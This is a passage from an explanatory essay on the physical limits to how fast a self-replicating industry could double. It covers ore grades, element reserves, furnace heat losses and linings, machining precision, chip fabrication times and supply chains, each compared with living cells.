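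In Chile, the largest copper producer, most of the copper industry's energy goes into mining and concentrating the ore. Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), a survey by the state copper commission, reports that the industry used 199,452 terajoules in 2024 to produce 5.5 million tonnes of copper, which works out at about 36 MJ per kilogram. Open-pit mining took 42 per cent of the energy and concentrating the ore took 29 per cent. Smelting took only 5 per cent, but that excludes the smelting of exported concentrate abroad.

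A 0.5 per cent copper ore is much richer in copper than air is in carbon dioxide, which makes up about one molecule in 2,400, so the ore's low copper content is not the whole problem. Separating carbon dioxide from air takes at least RT ln 2,400 ≈ 19 kilojoules per mole, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. This adds less than 1 MJ to the minimum energy for a kilogram of dry biomass. Air also carries the carbon dioxide to the plant, whereas miners have to break and move all the rock around the copper. Life's advantage therefore comes more from having its feedstock as a gas or in solution than from using common elements.

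This is much less of a problem for iron. Producing a kilogram of iron ore concentrate takes 0.15 MJ, according to Binder. A kilogram of iron takes about 1.4 kilograms of hematite, so mining and concentrating the ore account for roughly 0.2 of the 13 MJ needed to make a kilogram of steel. Nearly all the rest goes into removing the oxygen and processing the metal, most of it in furnaces, which also take time to heat and cool.

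Dilution could still slow a growing industry, because companies tend to mine the best ores first. Energy use in Chile's copper industry rose 54 per cent between 2010 and 2024, while output rose less than 2 per cent. Cochilco attributes the rising energy use to falling ore grades, harder rock, older and deeper mines, and greater use of seawater, which companies have to pump inland and often desalinate.

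The effect on a whole machine would be smaller. In the example robot, copper accounts for about 11 per cent of the energy used to produce the materials. If halving the ore grade doubled the energy for mining and concentrating copper, a kilogram of copper would take about 1.7 times as much energy to produce. The total for the robot's materials would rise by about 8 per cent, and the doubling time would rise by no more than that even if energy alone set it.

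### Running out of elements

A shortage can limit an industry's size without slowing its growth up to that point. Binder estimated the materials in a lightweight solar power system, a design he chose for fast replication, and compared them with the world's reserves. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, show how much power the system could supply before exhausting the reserves and how many doublings from today's 18 terawatts (TW) that would take.

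| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power when reserves run out (TW) | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.06 | at most 0.19 | about 60 | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | about 70 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | about 480 | 4.7 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | about 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Iron | 495 | 87,000 | about 3,200 | 7.5 |

The calculation assumes that nobody needs these elements for anything else and that worn-out equipment is recycled into new equipment. It gives the number of doublings but not how long each one takes. A system that doubled every month would run out of cesium in less than two months, and one that doubled every year would run out in less than two years. The size of the reserve would not slow the earlier doublings in either case.

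Reserves are also a poor measure of how much of an element exists. The US Geological Survey describes them as a working inventory of what mining companies can extract economically (USGS, 2026). Copper reserves are now more than 3.5 times as large as in 1970, even though companies have since mined much more copper than the 1970 reserves contained. New discoveries, better technology and higher prices can all add to reserves.

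Binder lists at least 90 billion tonnes of iodine resources, about 14,000 times the reserves, and notes that seawater could supply more iodine than present deposits, at a higher cost. Cesium may be harder to find, but only the panel's light-absorbing layer needs it, and he expects that other designs could avoid it.

He is less convincing about copper. He writes that it would become a constraint only once solar panels covered most of the world's land, which he equates with about 6,000 TW. By his own figures, copper reserves would run out at 1,100 TW. Even all the copper in identified deposits, which USGS puts at 1.5 billion tonnes for 2015, would last only until about 1,700 TW, less than a third of the 6,000 TW. His claim therefore depends on finding much more copper or using less of it.

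The rate of mining is a separate limit, and it does affect speed. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. Mining the 15.9 million tonnes needed for the first 18 TW would take about eight months, even if nobody else used any copper. Building the system in one month would require mining copper eight times as fast. The mines, trucks and mills would then have to multiply along with the solar panels, so they belong in any estimate of the doubling time.

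Mining of scarce elements has sometimes grown quickly. According to USGS, world lithium production rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 to 290,000 tonnes in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years. The earlier figure leaves out production in the United States, so the true growth was somewhat slower. Rare-earth production rose from 64,500 to 390,000 tonnes over the same period, doubling about every 12 years. But these rates depended on demand, prices and permits as well as digging speed, so they don't show how fast mines could expand if an automated industry needed them to.

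Living things run short of elements too. In many lakes, algae stop multiplying when they run out of phosphorus, which is why fertiliser washing off farmland can turn a lake green. In large parts of the ocean, the scarce element is iron. Iron may be only about 0.02 per cent of a bacterium, but without it the cell cannot make some of the proteins it uses to handle energy.

A shortage of an element, like a shortage of fuel, slows a cell's growth before stopping it. Poorer ore similarly slows a mine, which has to process more rock for the same amount of metal. Materials are easier to substitute in machines than in cells. An engineer who is short of copper can often use aluminium wire, whereas a bacterium cannot replace the phosphorus in its DNA.

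## Do furnaces and other high-temperature processes slow machines down?

Liquid iron leaves a blast furnace at about 1,500 °C, while *E. coli* grows fastest near human body temperature. Most of the materials in a machine, including steel, aluminium, copper, glass, cement and silicon, have to be heated in a furnace or a kiln at some point. The embodied energy figures already include the fuel and electricity for this, but heating may also slow production, because a furnace has to warm up before it can work and its products have to cool before they are useful.

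### Heat in place of enzymes

Only a fraction of molecular collisions, roughly e^(−ΔE/kT), have enough energy to cause a reaction. Enzymes raise this fraction by lowering the energy barrier ΔE, and furnaces raise it by increasing the temperature T. For example, a reaction with a barrier of 1 electronvolt is about nine trillion times faster at 1,000 °C than at 25 °C, so if it takes one second in the furnace, it would take nearly 300,000 years at 25 °C.

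A good enzyme can speed up a single reaction even more. The last step in making one family of DNA and RNA building blocks has a half-life of 78 million years in water, and its enzyme cuts this to 0.017 seconds. Wolfenden (2014), in *Massive Thermal Acceleration of the Emergence of Primordial Chemistry*, argues that heat sped up very slow reactions on the young Earth before enzymes existed.

Living cells can't combine enzymes with much heat, because hotter water breaks down the cells' molecules faster. In *Prediction of the Maximum Temperature for Life*, Bains, Xiao and Yu (2015) collected breakdown rates for 63 small molecules that cells use, as a first step towards predicting the temperature at which a cell's chemistry could no longer keep up with this breakdown.

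Metals and ceramics contain no such fragile molecules, and making them involves jobs that enzymes cannot do. A catalyst only speeds up a reaction that is already possible, so it cannot make carbon turn iron ore into metal below roughly 700 °C. Heat also melts metal so that it fills a mould, and fuses the grains of a ceramic powder without melting them. Electricity can replace heat in some reactions, as in copper refining, but it doesn't shape the metal.

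Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, found a similar contrast across a wider range of problems when they compared natural and engineered solutions using TRIZ, a Russian problem-solving system. The solutions were only 12 per cent similar. Engineers mostly solved problems by changing how they used energy, whereas organisms relied more on information and structure. But using energy is not necessarily slow, and the chemistry inside a furnace can be very quick.

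### From ore to a cold bar of steel

A steelworks loads iron ore, limestone and coke (coal baked until it is nearly pure carbon) into the top of a blast furnace and blows in hot air near the bottom. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which rises and removes oxygen from the descending ore. After roughly eight hours, the iron reaches the bottom as a liquid containing about 4 per cent carbon, which would make it brittle once it solidifies. In a second vessel, a jet of oxygen burns off most of the carbon, turning perhaps 300 tonnes of iron into steel in about 20 minutes.

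The liquid steel then flows through a water-cooled copper mould, where its surface solidifies, and water sprays solidify the rest within half an hour or so. A torch cuts the steel into bars called billets. Binder allows 18 hours for the billets to cool in air enough for machines to handle them. Not counting waits between steps, getting from ore to cold billet takes a little over a day, and about two-thirds of that is cooling.

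Some of the cooling is avoidable. Many steelworks send billets to the rolling mill while they are still hot, which also saves fuel on reheating. Water cools billets faster than air does, but it can crack some steels. Bigger pieces are harder to cool quickly, and a large casting may sit in its sand mould for days because the sand holds the heat in.

### Why furnaces are big

Heat escapes from a furnace through its walls, but its output depends on its volume. Doubling the width of a furnace gives it four times the wall area and eight times the volume, so it loses half as much heat for each kilogram it makes. Suppose a cube-shaped furnace makes two tonnes of iron a day for each cubic metre inside, about what a blast furnace manages, and two kilowatts of heat leak through each square metre of wall. Then:

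heat lost per kilogram of iron ≈ 0.5 MJ / width of the furnace in metres

A furnace ten metres wide loses 0.05 MJ of heat per kilogram, which is small compared with the 13 MJ it takes to make a kilogram of steel, but a furnace ten centimetres wide loses 5 MJ. The smaller furnace would also need walls of insulating brick about 20 centimetres thick to limit the heat loss to two kilowatts per square metre, and the brick would take up more than 100 times as much space as the iron.

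A self-copying system could make its own steel in small furnaces, but much of its work would then go into replacing lost heat and making extra brick. It therefore needs at least one fairly large furnace, plus kilns for its bricks and ceramics, so its smallest practical size is closer to that of a factory than a single robot. A bacterium works at the temperature of its surroundings, so it doesn't need to be large enough to include a furnace.

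This makes it harder to start small, but it does little to slow an industry that is already large. The world makes nearly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Adding one of the biggest blast furnaces, which make about four million tonnes a year, would increase that by only 0.2 per cent.

Aluminium smelters grow by adding more cells, or pots, which are shallow tanks of molten salt. In each cell, an electric current splits aluminium oxide and also keeps the tank hot. The cells at Qatalum, a smelter in Qatar, run at 956 °C and take 300,000 amperes at only 4.2 volts. The smelter has 704 cells in two lines, according to MEED's *The Qatalum smelter takes shape*. Wiring the 352 cells of each line in series raises the voltage to about 1,480, which is more convenient.

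### Furnaces that need furnaces

A furnace also needs a lining that stays solid in contact with molten metal. Manufacturers fire these linings, called refractories, in other furnaces, which need linings of their own. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". The essay, published on the deep-space exploration website Centauri Dreams, is about probes that would land on an asteroid and build copies of themselves from the rock.

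Marinko trained as a metallurgist and has spent his career in industrial process engineering. He accepts that physics allows such probes, but he knows of no study that works through the lining problem at the level of actual industrial processes. Ore processing on Earth also relies on gravity, water and air, and an asteroid has almost no gravity and no air. Smelting needs carbon or hydrogen to remove oxygen from the ore, and the probe would have to recycle its chemicals because it could not easily replace them.

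Readers suggested melting metal without a container, by holding it in place with magnetic fields and heating it with an induction coil. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) conceded that this could work for the nickel-iron already present as metal in some asteroids, but pointed out that a crucible also keeps heat in. A bare surface of liquid iron at 1,600 °C radiates about 280 kilowatts per square metre, more than 100 times the leak through the furnace wall in the earlier example.

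Floating the metal doesn't remove oxygen from ore either, since that has to happen in a hot, enclosed space. Marinko considered a method that the Swedish company Höganäs has used for decades, which turns iron oxide into iron powder without melting it. A factory can then press the powder into shape and heat it until the grains fuse. This avoids crucibles and casting, but it requires long tunnel furnaces, which still need linings.

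*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) takes the opposite view. In Marinko's summary of the argument, crude tools make better tools in stages until the system can make everything. Marinko does not think this is impossible, but he wants to know how many stages there are and how much mass, energy and time each one needs. He also accepts one reader's estimate that the lining problem might take a decade or two to solve, and he considers it a research task rather than an insurmountable obstacle.

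The argument is strongest for a machine that starts with bare rock. On Earth, brickworks and furnaces already supply each other, so nobody has to find the first furnace lining. Marinko draws a similar distinction, writing that the probe lacks the ores, water, air and earlier industry that people could use. An automated industry that grew out of today's factories would have all of these.

It would still have to make more linings as it grew, so the time spent making them counts towards its doubling time. But the amount is small. Firebrick accounts for less than 3 per cent of the energy needed to build Binder's smelting cell. The cell's graphite blocks, which hold the metal as well as carry the current, account for much more, and they too have to be baked in a furnace. Linings also last a long time. AlCircle's *Potline turnaround* gives a life of 1,500 to 3,000 days, or about four to eight years,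 for those in aluminium cells.

### How long the steps take

Binder estimated how long materials would spend in each step of making his lightweight solar power system. He assumed plentiful robots, neighbouring factories and no queues, so his times cover only the physical processing. Most steps take a few hours. The longer manufacturing steps are below, with typical industrial temperatures added.

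| Step | Time (days) | Temperature | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining copper or nickel with electricity | 7 | about 60 °C | a stronger current would make the deposit rough |
| Making aluminium with electricity | 1 | about 960 °C | turnover of the molten salt bath |
| Firing porcelain | 1 | above 1,200 °C | heating and cooling the kiln |
| Cooling steel billets | 0.75 | starts near 900 °C | loss of heat to the air |
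| Cracking hydrocarbons for plastics | 0.5 | about 800 °C | time in the reactor |

These figures are rough. The one-day figure for aluminium fits Qatalum's practice, where a cell makes 2.27 tonnes a day and workers normally draw off 1.9 tonnes at a time, about every 20 hours. The half-day figure for cracking looks high, because hydrocarbons pass through an ordinary steam cracker in less than a second.

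The slowest step takes place in warm, acidic water rather than in a furnace. A copper refinery hangs plates of impure copper in a bath and passes a current through it, which dissolves the plates and deposits purer copper on others. If the current is too strong, the copper grows in branching needles that can short-circuit the plates. At a typical current of 300 amperes per square metre, the deposit thickens by about a millimetre a day.

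A week therefore produces a layer about seven millimetres thick. The week is partly a choice, because a refinery could remove thinner plates sooner, though this would require more handling. Building more tanks would increase copper output but would not make any one plate grow faster.

None of these waits has to stop production, because another batch can start while the last one cools. They still matter to a growing industry, because material in process cannot yet be used for growth. If the industry doubles every T days, a delay of τ days multiplies the cost of an input by 2^(τ/T). A one-day delay therefore adds 7 per cent to the cost if the industry doubles every ten days, but only 0.2 per cent if it doubles every year.

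Binder applied the same reasoning to his whole power system. In a version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the average delay, weighted by the energy each step uses, is 2.4 days. This raises the shortest possible doubling time from 7.2 to 8.7 days, before he includes the factories.

Much of the delay is unrelated to heat. About two-thirds of the energy is delayed by only one or two days, mainly while robots install the equipment and the Sun comes up. Copper and nickel refining takes a week, but it affects about 4 per cent of the energy.

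### An aluminium cell that repays itself in 16 days

A process can be quick and still need a lot of equipment. Payback time measures this. It is the time a piece of equipment or a sector needs to produce as much of its own output as building it consumed. For his aluminium cell, Binder does the sum in embodied energy. Building the cell takes about 2.6 terajoules (TJ, or millions of MJ), of which the graphite blocks account for 60 per cent. The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, and at 76 MJ per kilogram that comes to about 62 TJ:

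payback time ≈ 2.6 / 62 × 365 ≈ 16 days

The output is realistic. Producing each atom of aluminium takes three electrons, so the current limits how much metal a cell can make. At 300,000 amperes the limit is 2.4 tonnes a day. MEED reports 2.27 tonnes a day for Qatalum, which is about 830 tonnes a year.

Building the cell takes little energy compared with producing the aluminium that comes out of it, since in 16 days it makes aluminium that took as much energy to produce as the cell did. It could not build another cell in that time, because it uses energy rather than producing it, and nobody can make graphite or concrete out of aluminium. Other factories would have to make the rest of the next cell at the same pace. In two days, the cell would make enough aluminium to replace the four tonnes or so inside it.

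A single cell is also only a small part of a smelter. Habib and Riverin (2019), in *Commissioning and Start-up of Alba Line 6 Project*, describe a 424-cell expansion in Bahrain that included its own carbon plant, a building for casting the metal and an 1,800-megawatt power station. The cells were designed to use 0.41 kilograms of carbon per kilogram of aluminium. At that rate, Binder's cell would use about 330 tonnes of carbon a year, more than seven times the amount it contains.

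Power is the largest omission. The Bahrain cells need 12.83 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of aluminium, so Binder's cell would draw about 1.2 megawatts. According to Binder, solar panels now take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. If such panels powered the cell, making them would take about 37 TJ, or 14 times as much energy as making the cell. Binder counts the power supply and other plants elsewhere in his model, so the omission is not a mistake in his total, but it makes 16 days a poor guide to how fast a smelter could copy itself.

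He also used economic data from 2017 to calculate the equivalent figure for the existing American aluminium sector, and got 38 days. That figure assumes that factories run at emergency levels and use electricity instead of fossil fuels. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.4, perhaps partly because the one for the sector covers the refineries that make aluminium oxide as well as the smelters. Such a modest difference suggests that his cell does not depend on an extreme design.

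### Building and starting a real smelter

Real smelters take far longer than this to build. In Bahrain, the first metal came 24 months after the order to proceed, which Habib and Riverin say was six months faster than the industry standard, and the last cell started after 31 months. Rio Tinto planned two and a half years of construction for 96 new cells in Quebec, according to Creamer Media's *AP60 low-carbon aluminium smelter expansion, Canada*. Start-up of the cells began in March and should last until the end of 2026, according to Zeno.FM's *Rio Tinto commissions low carbon aluminium smelter expansion in Quebec*. A smelter in Finland has a similar schedule, with an investment decision in 2027 and first metal in the second half of 2029, according to Daly and Devitt's *Arctial aluminum plant in Finland targets production launch in H2 2029*.

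The effect of building time on growth is easy to estimate. Suppose a plant takes L days to build, uses its materials evenly over that period, and then has a payback time of P days. If all its output can go into new plants, then:

doubling time = L × ln 2 / ln(1 + L/P)

| Building time | Doubling time if payback takes 16 days | Doubling time if payback takes 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | 26 days |
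| 5 weeks | 21 days | 37 days |
| 24 months | about 130 days | about 170 days |

These are best cases, because they treat power and everything else outside the plant as free. The doubling time can be shorter than the building time because a working plant pays for many others while they are under construction. At a 16-day payback, one cell would pay for about 46 more in two years. Builders would have to work on all of them at once, which would take many cranes and construction robots.

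Little of the delay in Bahrain came from heat. Suppliers sent operating manuals late, and parts of the carbon plant were not ready in time. Workers sealed more than 5,000 anodes (the carbon blocks that carry current into the molten salt) by hand, and cut slots in more than 20,000 with concrete saws. Once a section was ready, they started an average of nearly four cells a day, with a peak of eight. Better planning and more labour could shorten much of this.

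With robots doing the work, Binder expects most plants to take two or three weeks to build and the hottest ones, including the aluminium cell, up to five. The hot plants need an extra week or two to start up because their linings crack if they warm too quickly. Cutting two weeks from the five-week case would reduce the doubling time from 21 days to about 17. If building took 24 months, saving two weeks would make a difference of about 2 per cent.

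## What does the need for precise parts cost?

A steel bar shrinks by more than 1 per cent as it cools from 1,000 °C to room temperature. A part 100 millimetres long therefore shrinks by over a millimetre, but a bearing seat may need to be accurate to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Most parts that need to fit closely go from the furnace to machines that cut or grind them to size, and then somebody has to measure them. Cells make parts that fit together far more closely without using any measuring instruments.

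### Why cells don't need to measure

All molecules of one kind are identical. In his 1873 lecture *Molecules*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued for this using hydrogen. If some hydrogen molecules were slightly heavier than others, chemists could separate them into a denser and a lighter kind of hydrogen. Nobody had managed this, so Maxwell concluded that the molecules were all the same. Chemists later found that about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is a heavier form, deuterium, but all deuterium atoms are identical too, and their bonds are almost the same length as those of ordinary hydrogen.

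Atoms also bond at set distances. Two singly bonded carbon atoms settle about 0.154 millionths of a millimetre apart, because they repel each other at shorter distances and attract each other at longer ones. A ribosome only has to bring two amino acids roughly into position, and the bond pulls them into place. Once the protein has folded, it sticks firmly only to molecules that fit it, and the rest drift away.

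When cells make mistakes, they put the wrong part in a place rather than make a part the wrong size. A ribosome adds a wrong amino acid perhaps once in every 5,000, so about 8 per cent of proteins 400 amino acids long contain an error. Many of these proteins still work, and the cell breaks down many of those that don't. The cell makes the next protein from the gene rather than by copying the faulty protein, so the mistake isn't passed on.

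Supporters of molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products with machines that position individual molecules, hope to use the same property of bonds. One of them argues on Soft Machines, physicist Richard Jones's blog, that atoms "snap" into position, so such a machine could make products as precise as itself. Jones replies that bonds on a real surface vary, so a step that works in one place may fail in another.

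### How small errors jam a bearing

A machinist can cut a metal shaft to any diameter, so the diameter may be slightly wrong. Designers therefore give each important dimension a tolerance, the amount it may deviate from the drawing. Even when every part is within its tolerance, the errors can add up.

Suppose a gear, a spacer and two bearings sit side by side on a shaft, inside a slot in a metal housing. The four parts should measure 100 millimetres in total and the slot 100.1, which leaves a gap of 0.1 millimetres. The length of each part and the width of the slot each have a tolerance of ±0.03 millimetres. If each part is 0.03 millimetres too long and the slot is 0.03 too narrow, the errors total 0.15 millimetres, and the parts are 0.05 millimetres too long for the slot. Forcing them in would squeeze the bearings and make them bind, even though every part passed inspection.

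A tolerance of ±0.02 millimetres would guarantee a fit but mean slower cutting and more rejected parts. The designer could instead rely on the errors partly cancelling. If they are random and independent, they add up to only about √5 × 0.03 ≈ 0.07 millimetres, so jams would be rare.

This doesn't work if the errors have a common cause. A worn cutting tool leaves a little too much metal everywhere, which makes the parts too long and the slot too narrow. If it leaves an extra 0.02 millimetres on each dimension, the average gap shrinks to zero and about half the assemblies jam. A self-copying factory would have to keep checking its tools as well as its parts.

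### Making parts more precise than the machine

This suggests an objection to self-copying machines in general. If a lathe always made parts a little less accurate than its own, each generation of lathes would be worse than the last, until one no longer worked. Some kinds of copies do get worse in this way. *Cyclic fabrication systems* (Sitaker, 2020), a survey of tools that can reproduce themselves, gives the example of clay seals made by pressing each seal into the clay of the next. The pattern shrinks and loses detail with each copy.

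Precision engineering avoids this problem because a worker can measure a part, remove a little material where it is wrong, and measure again. The accuracy comes from the measurements, so the tools can be crude. According to Sitaker, a patient person can grind a telescope mirror to within a fraction of a wavelength of light using pitch, fine abrasive, two glass blanks, a razor blade and a candle.

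Flat surfaces show how this can work without even an accurate ruler. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth described the method in 1840. A worker spreads dye on a metal plate, rubs it against another to find where they touch, and scrapes down the high spots. Two plates can fit each other perfectly without being flat, if one bulges and the other is hollow. A third plate reveals this, because if plates B and C both fit a bulging plate A, both are hollow and can't fit each other. The worker keeps scraping until every pair fits.

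CircuitousRoot, a website about old workshop methods, calls the usual explanation too simple. For example, three plates with the same slight twist can fit in every pairing, so the worker also has to compare each pair with one plate turned 90 degrees.

The method needs no precision tools, but Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) describes it as necessarily slow. If a plate starts 0.1 millimetres out of flat and each round of dyeing, rubbing and scraping removes 0.005 millimetres, it needs about 20 rounds, and the work must be done on three plates. The finished plates also wear. Chest of Books' *Finishing Of Surface Plates*, an old workshop text, recommends using the best plate only for the final checks and allowing only about three rubs on it. Manufacturers still make the finest sliding surfaces in machine tools by scraping, according to CircuitousRoot.

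But a growing industry would rarely have to start from scratch. Any of the three plates can serve as the standard for making more, according to the 1912 paper *The testing of plane surfaces*. Twenty doublings would turn one workshop into about a million. If each new workshop copied its standard from an older one and added a random error of the same size, the errors after 20 generations would be only about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large as after one. Any workshop could also make a new set of three plates.

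Other methods improve precision by averaging. In lapping, loose abrasive between two surfaces wears down the high spots of both. Factories finish bearing balls in a similar way, rolling thousands at a time between grooved plates. The largest balls carry the most load and wear fastest, so the batch converges on one size without anyone adjusting each ball.

Screws can improve in a similar way. A lathe cuts a screw thread by moving the cutting tool with a screw of its own, the leadscrew. If the nut on the leadscrew grips 50 threads at once and gives slightly, random errors in their spacing partly cancel, leaving about a seventh of the error of a single thread. Averaging can't correct a leadscrew whose threads are all slightly too far apart, so somebody still has to check the total length against a standard.

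Precise finishing uses up tools as well as time. Sitaker reports that grinding typically removes 2 to 200 times as much material as the grinding wheel loses. For an ordinary cutting tool, the ratio ranges from tens of thousands into the millions. Machine shops therefore cut a part to nearly the right size first and grind off only the last bit.

Sitaker thinks finer measuring instruments are harder to make than finer parts. Machines can take advantage of identical atoms here too. Atoms of one kind give off light of the same wavelengths everywhere, and instruments that use this light as a ruler can measure lengths to much less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Machines can therefore make parts as precise as their own, and the need for precision then adds only the time spent on finishing and checking.

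### Four months to make a chip

Computer chips are the hardest case because they need chemical purity as well as accurate shapes. Their silicon typically contains less than one unwanted atom in a billion. Manufacturers turn crude silicon into a gas, distil it, deposit it on hot rods over several days, melt it again and slowly pull a single large crystal from the liquid. They then saw the crystal into thin wafers, each holding many chips.

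Manufacturers then add tiny, controlled amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts electricity. These early steps affect everything that follows, and SFA Oxford, a consultancy, warns about even minor deviations in the dose or the quality of the crystal.

The factory builds the circuits in layers. For most layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, etches the pattern or adds material, and inspects the result. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, quotes a 2021 industry estimate that processing a wafer takes up to 1,400 steps. An average wafer takes about 12 weeks to process, and an advanced one takes 14 to 20 weeks. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them can take another six weeks.

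The most advanced chips in production belong to the "2-nanometre" generation, which is a marketing name rather than a measurement. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a wafer of these chips typically takes 120 days to make. Ishimaru, a speaker from the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, gives nearly six months for an advanced wafer. Rapidus hopes to win customers with faster production, so it has a reason to give high figures for its competitors, but 120 days is within the earlier industry range.

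Wafers spend most of this time queuing for expensive machines that they return to again and again, according to EmbeddedRelated. In the simplest model of a queue, with jobs arriving at random, the total time is 1 / (1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. If a machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, the total is ten times the processing time. With 50 per cent more machines, each would be busy 60 per cent of the time, and the total would fall to 2.5 times. Real factories schedule their work better than this, but they still have to choose between buying more machines and waiting longer.

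Rapidus says it can make a 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days, or 15 days for an urgent order, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. As early evidence, Converge Digest (2025) reports that the company had working transistors 12 days after its first wafers entered the factory, although a test transistor needs far less wiring than a finished chip. But processing wafers singly means that some machines handle fewer wafers and the equipment costs more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

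Building the factory takes much longer than making a wafer in it. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a leaflet from the Semiconductor Industry Association, gives an average of 18 to 24 months. C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors in April 2026 that construction takes two to three years and reaching full production another one to two, according to *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026). Wei was answering questions about a possible new competitor, so he had little reason to understate the difficulty.

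Rapidus is a recent example. It broke ground in September 2023, received its first machine for printing the finest patterns in December 2024 and began processing its first wafers in June 2025. Installing and adjusting equipment took only about six of those 21 months, but the company plans to start mass production in 2027, at least a year and a half after the first wafers.

Part of that period goes into finding settings that produce enough working chips. This takes about a year for advanced chips and three to six months for older ones, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. A copy of a working factory should need less time for this, which is why Intel has long copied its own factories in great detail.

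### What a delay does to growth

A wafer takes four months to make. This delay slows an industry only while it is growing, because the wafers finished today were started four months ago, when the industry was smaller. The same is true of the time steel takes to cool.

Suppose each working machine makes b new machines a year, and each new machine takes τ years from start to finish. The number of machines then grows at a continuous rate r that satisfies:

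r = b × e^(−rτ)

Without a delay, r equals b, but with one, raising b increases r much less. This is because the faster the industry grows, the smaller it was, relative to its present size, when it started the machines it is finishing today. The table shows the resulting doubling times. The last column assumes that only the chips take 120 days and that they account for 5 per cent of the work of making a machine.

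| New machines per machine per year | No delay | 15 days for everything | 120 days for everything | 120 days for chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 263 days | 326 days | 258 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 34 days | 76 days | 36 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 8.5 days | 33 days | 17 days |

The time it takes to make chips adds only 2 per cent to the doubling time of the slowest industry, but it makes the fastest industry's doubling time about seven times as long. Today's production times are therefore a weak objection to the forecast that robots could double in about a year, but a serious objection to a doubling time of days.

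The time to build chip factories matters more. Suppose a new factory takes three years to reach full production, the shortest total consistent with Wei's figures. An industry that doubled every year would have to start building factories for eight times its current needs. One that doubled every month would have to plan for 2³⁶, or almost 70 billion, times its current needs, which is impossible. It would have to build chip factories much faster, or use a stock of chips that would soon run out. Automation could speed up construction, but nobody has shown how much it could shorten the time needed to adjust the equipment.

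### How much precision does a machine need?

Most of a machine, by weight, can be made fairly imprecisely. Concrete, graphite and firebrick make up 77 per cent of Binder's aluminium cell, and an error of a few millimetres in most of these blocks would do little harm. A robot needs closer fits, but mainly where parts meet or move. The outside of its arm can stay as it came from the mould, while a machinist finishes the places that hold the bearings and gears.

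The share of the work spent on finishing and checking limits how much time precision can add. If finishing and checking were a fifth of the work of making a robot, removing them would shorten its doubling time by at most a fifth, not counting any time spent waiting.

Sensors and software can also make up for some errors. A typical industrial robot arm returns to the same point to within a tenth of a millimetre or less. But when its controller calculates a new position, the arm may miss it by a millimetre or more, partly because its links are not exactly the length specified in the software. Technicians can measure the real arm and correct the software, which often reduces the error to a few tenths of a millimetre. Machine tool controllers can similarly store a table of the errors in a leadscrew and adjust each movement to cancel them.

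These corrections work only for errors that stay the same or that a sensor can detect in time. They can't free a bearing that binds or make a rough ball roll smoothly. A camera on a robot's hand can guide a peg to a hole that is half a millimetre out of place, but it can't help if the peg is too thick.

Chipmakers use measurement to correct their processes too. Rapidus (2025) says it can adjust the process on one wafer, inspect the result and, if it is good, apply the change to the wafers that follow. The company hopes this will shorten the search for good settings from about a year to between three and six months. Futurum notes that current testing has not yet shown whether the method can do this.

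A machine that corrects errors with software also needs more sensors and chips, which take a long time to make. But a chip that controls a motor can be much simpler than one that runs advanced AI. The 6502, a popular processor from 1975, needed only seven masks and took two to eight weeks to make, according to EmbeddedRelated. A more capable chip from the 28-nanometre generation, introduced around 2011, needs 40 to 50 masks and takes roughly 40 days. If the robots in the middle row of the table could use such chips throughout, their doubling time would be about 27.5 days instead of 36.

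## What does it cost to build a machine from parts made in many factories?

A robot's chips come from one industry, and its motors, bearings and batteries come from others. A bearing factory buys steel, grinding wheels and electricity from suppliers that have suppliers of their own. None of these factories could make a copy of itself, but a bacterium makes all its proteins, and nearly all its other parts, inside a single membrane.

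The replicating unit in industry is therefore the whole network of mines, power stations and factories. It can grow only as fast as its facilities can supply one another, and a small piece of it can't keep growing without deliveries from the rest.

### Living things have suppliers too

A fruit fly can't make about half of the 20 amino acids in its proteins, or the sterols (fatty molecules related to cholesterol) in its membranes. It gets them from the yeast it eats. Some parasitic bacteria depend on other species even more. *Mycoplasma* bacteria take most of their amino acids and fats from their hosts, and *Chlamydia* can take ATP from the cell it infects.

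In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe an extreme case. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus into a test tube and kept supplying it with nucleotides and the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer needed the genes for making that enzyme or the virus's outer coat. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 nucleotides had replaced the original RNA, which was 4,500 nucleotides long. The short strands multiplied extremely fast, but only in the test tube.

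Freitas and Merkle conclude that it makes no sense to describe how well something replicates without saying what it takes in. They use a joke example from a 1980 NASA study, reported in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Freitas and Gilbreath. A robot replicates by inserting a fuse into other robots that are otherwise complete. If this took ten seconds, the number of robots would double every ten seconds, but whoever built the nearly finished robots would have done almost all the work.

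The mathematician John von Neumann gave his imaginary self-copying machine a harder job. It floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them out one at a time, checks each against its instructions and joins the right ones together. It then copies the instructions into the new machine. But the parts are already finished, so the machine still doesn't have to make them.

| Replicator | What it takes in | What it does itself |
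|---|---|---|
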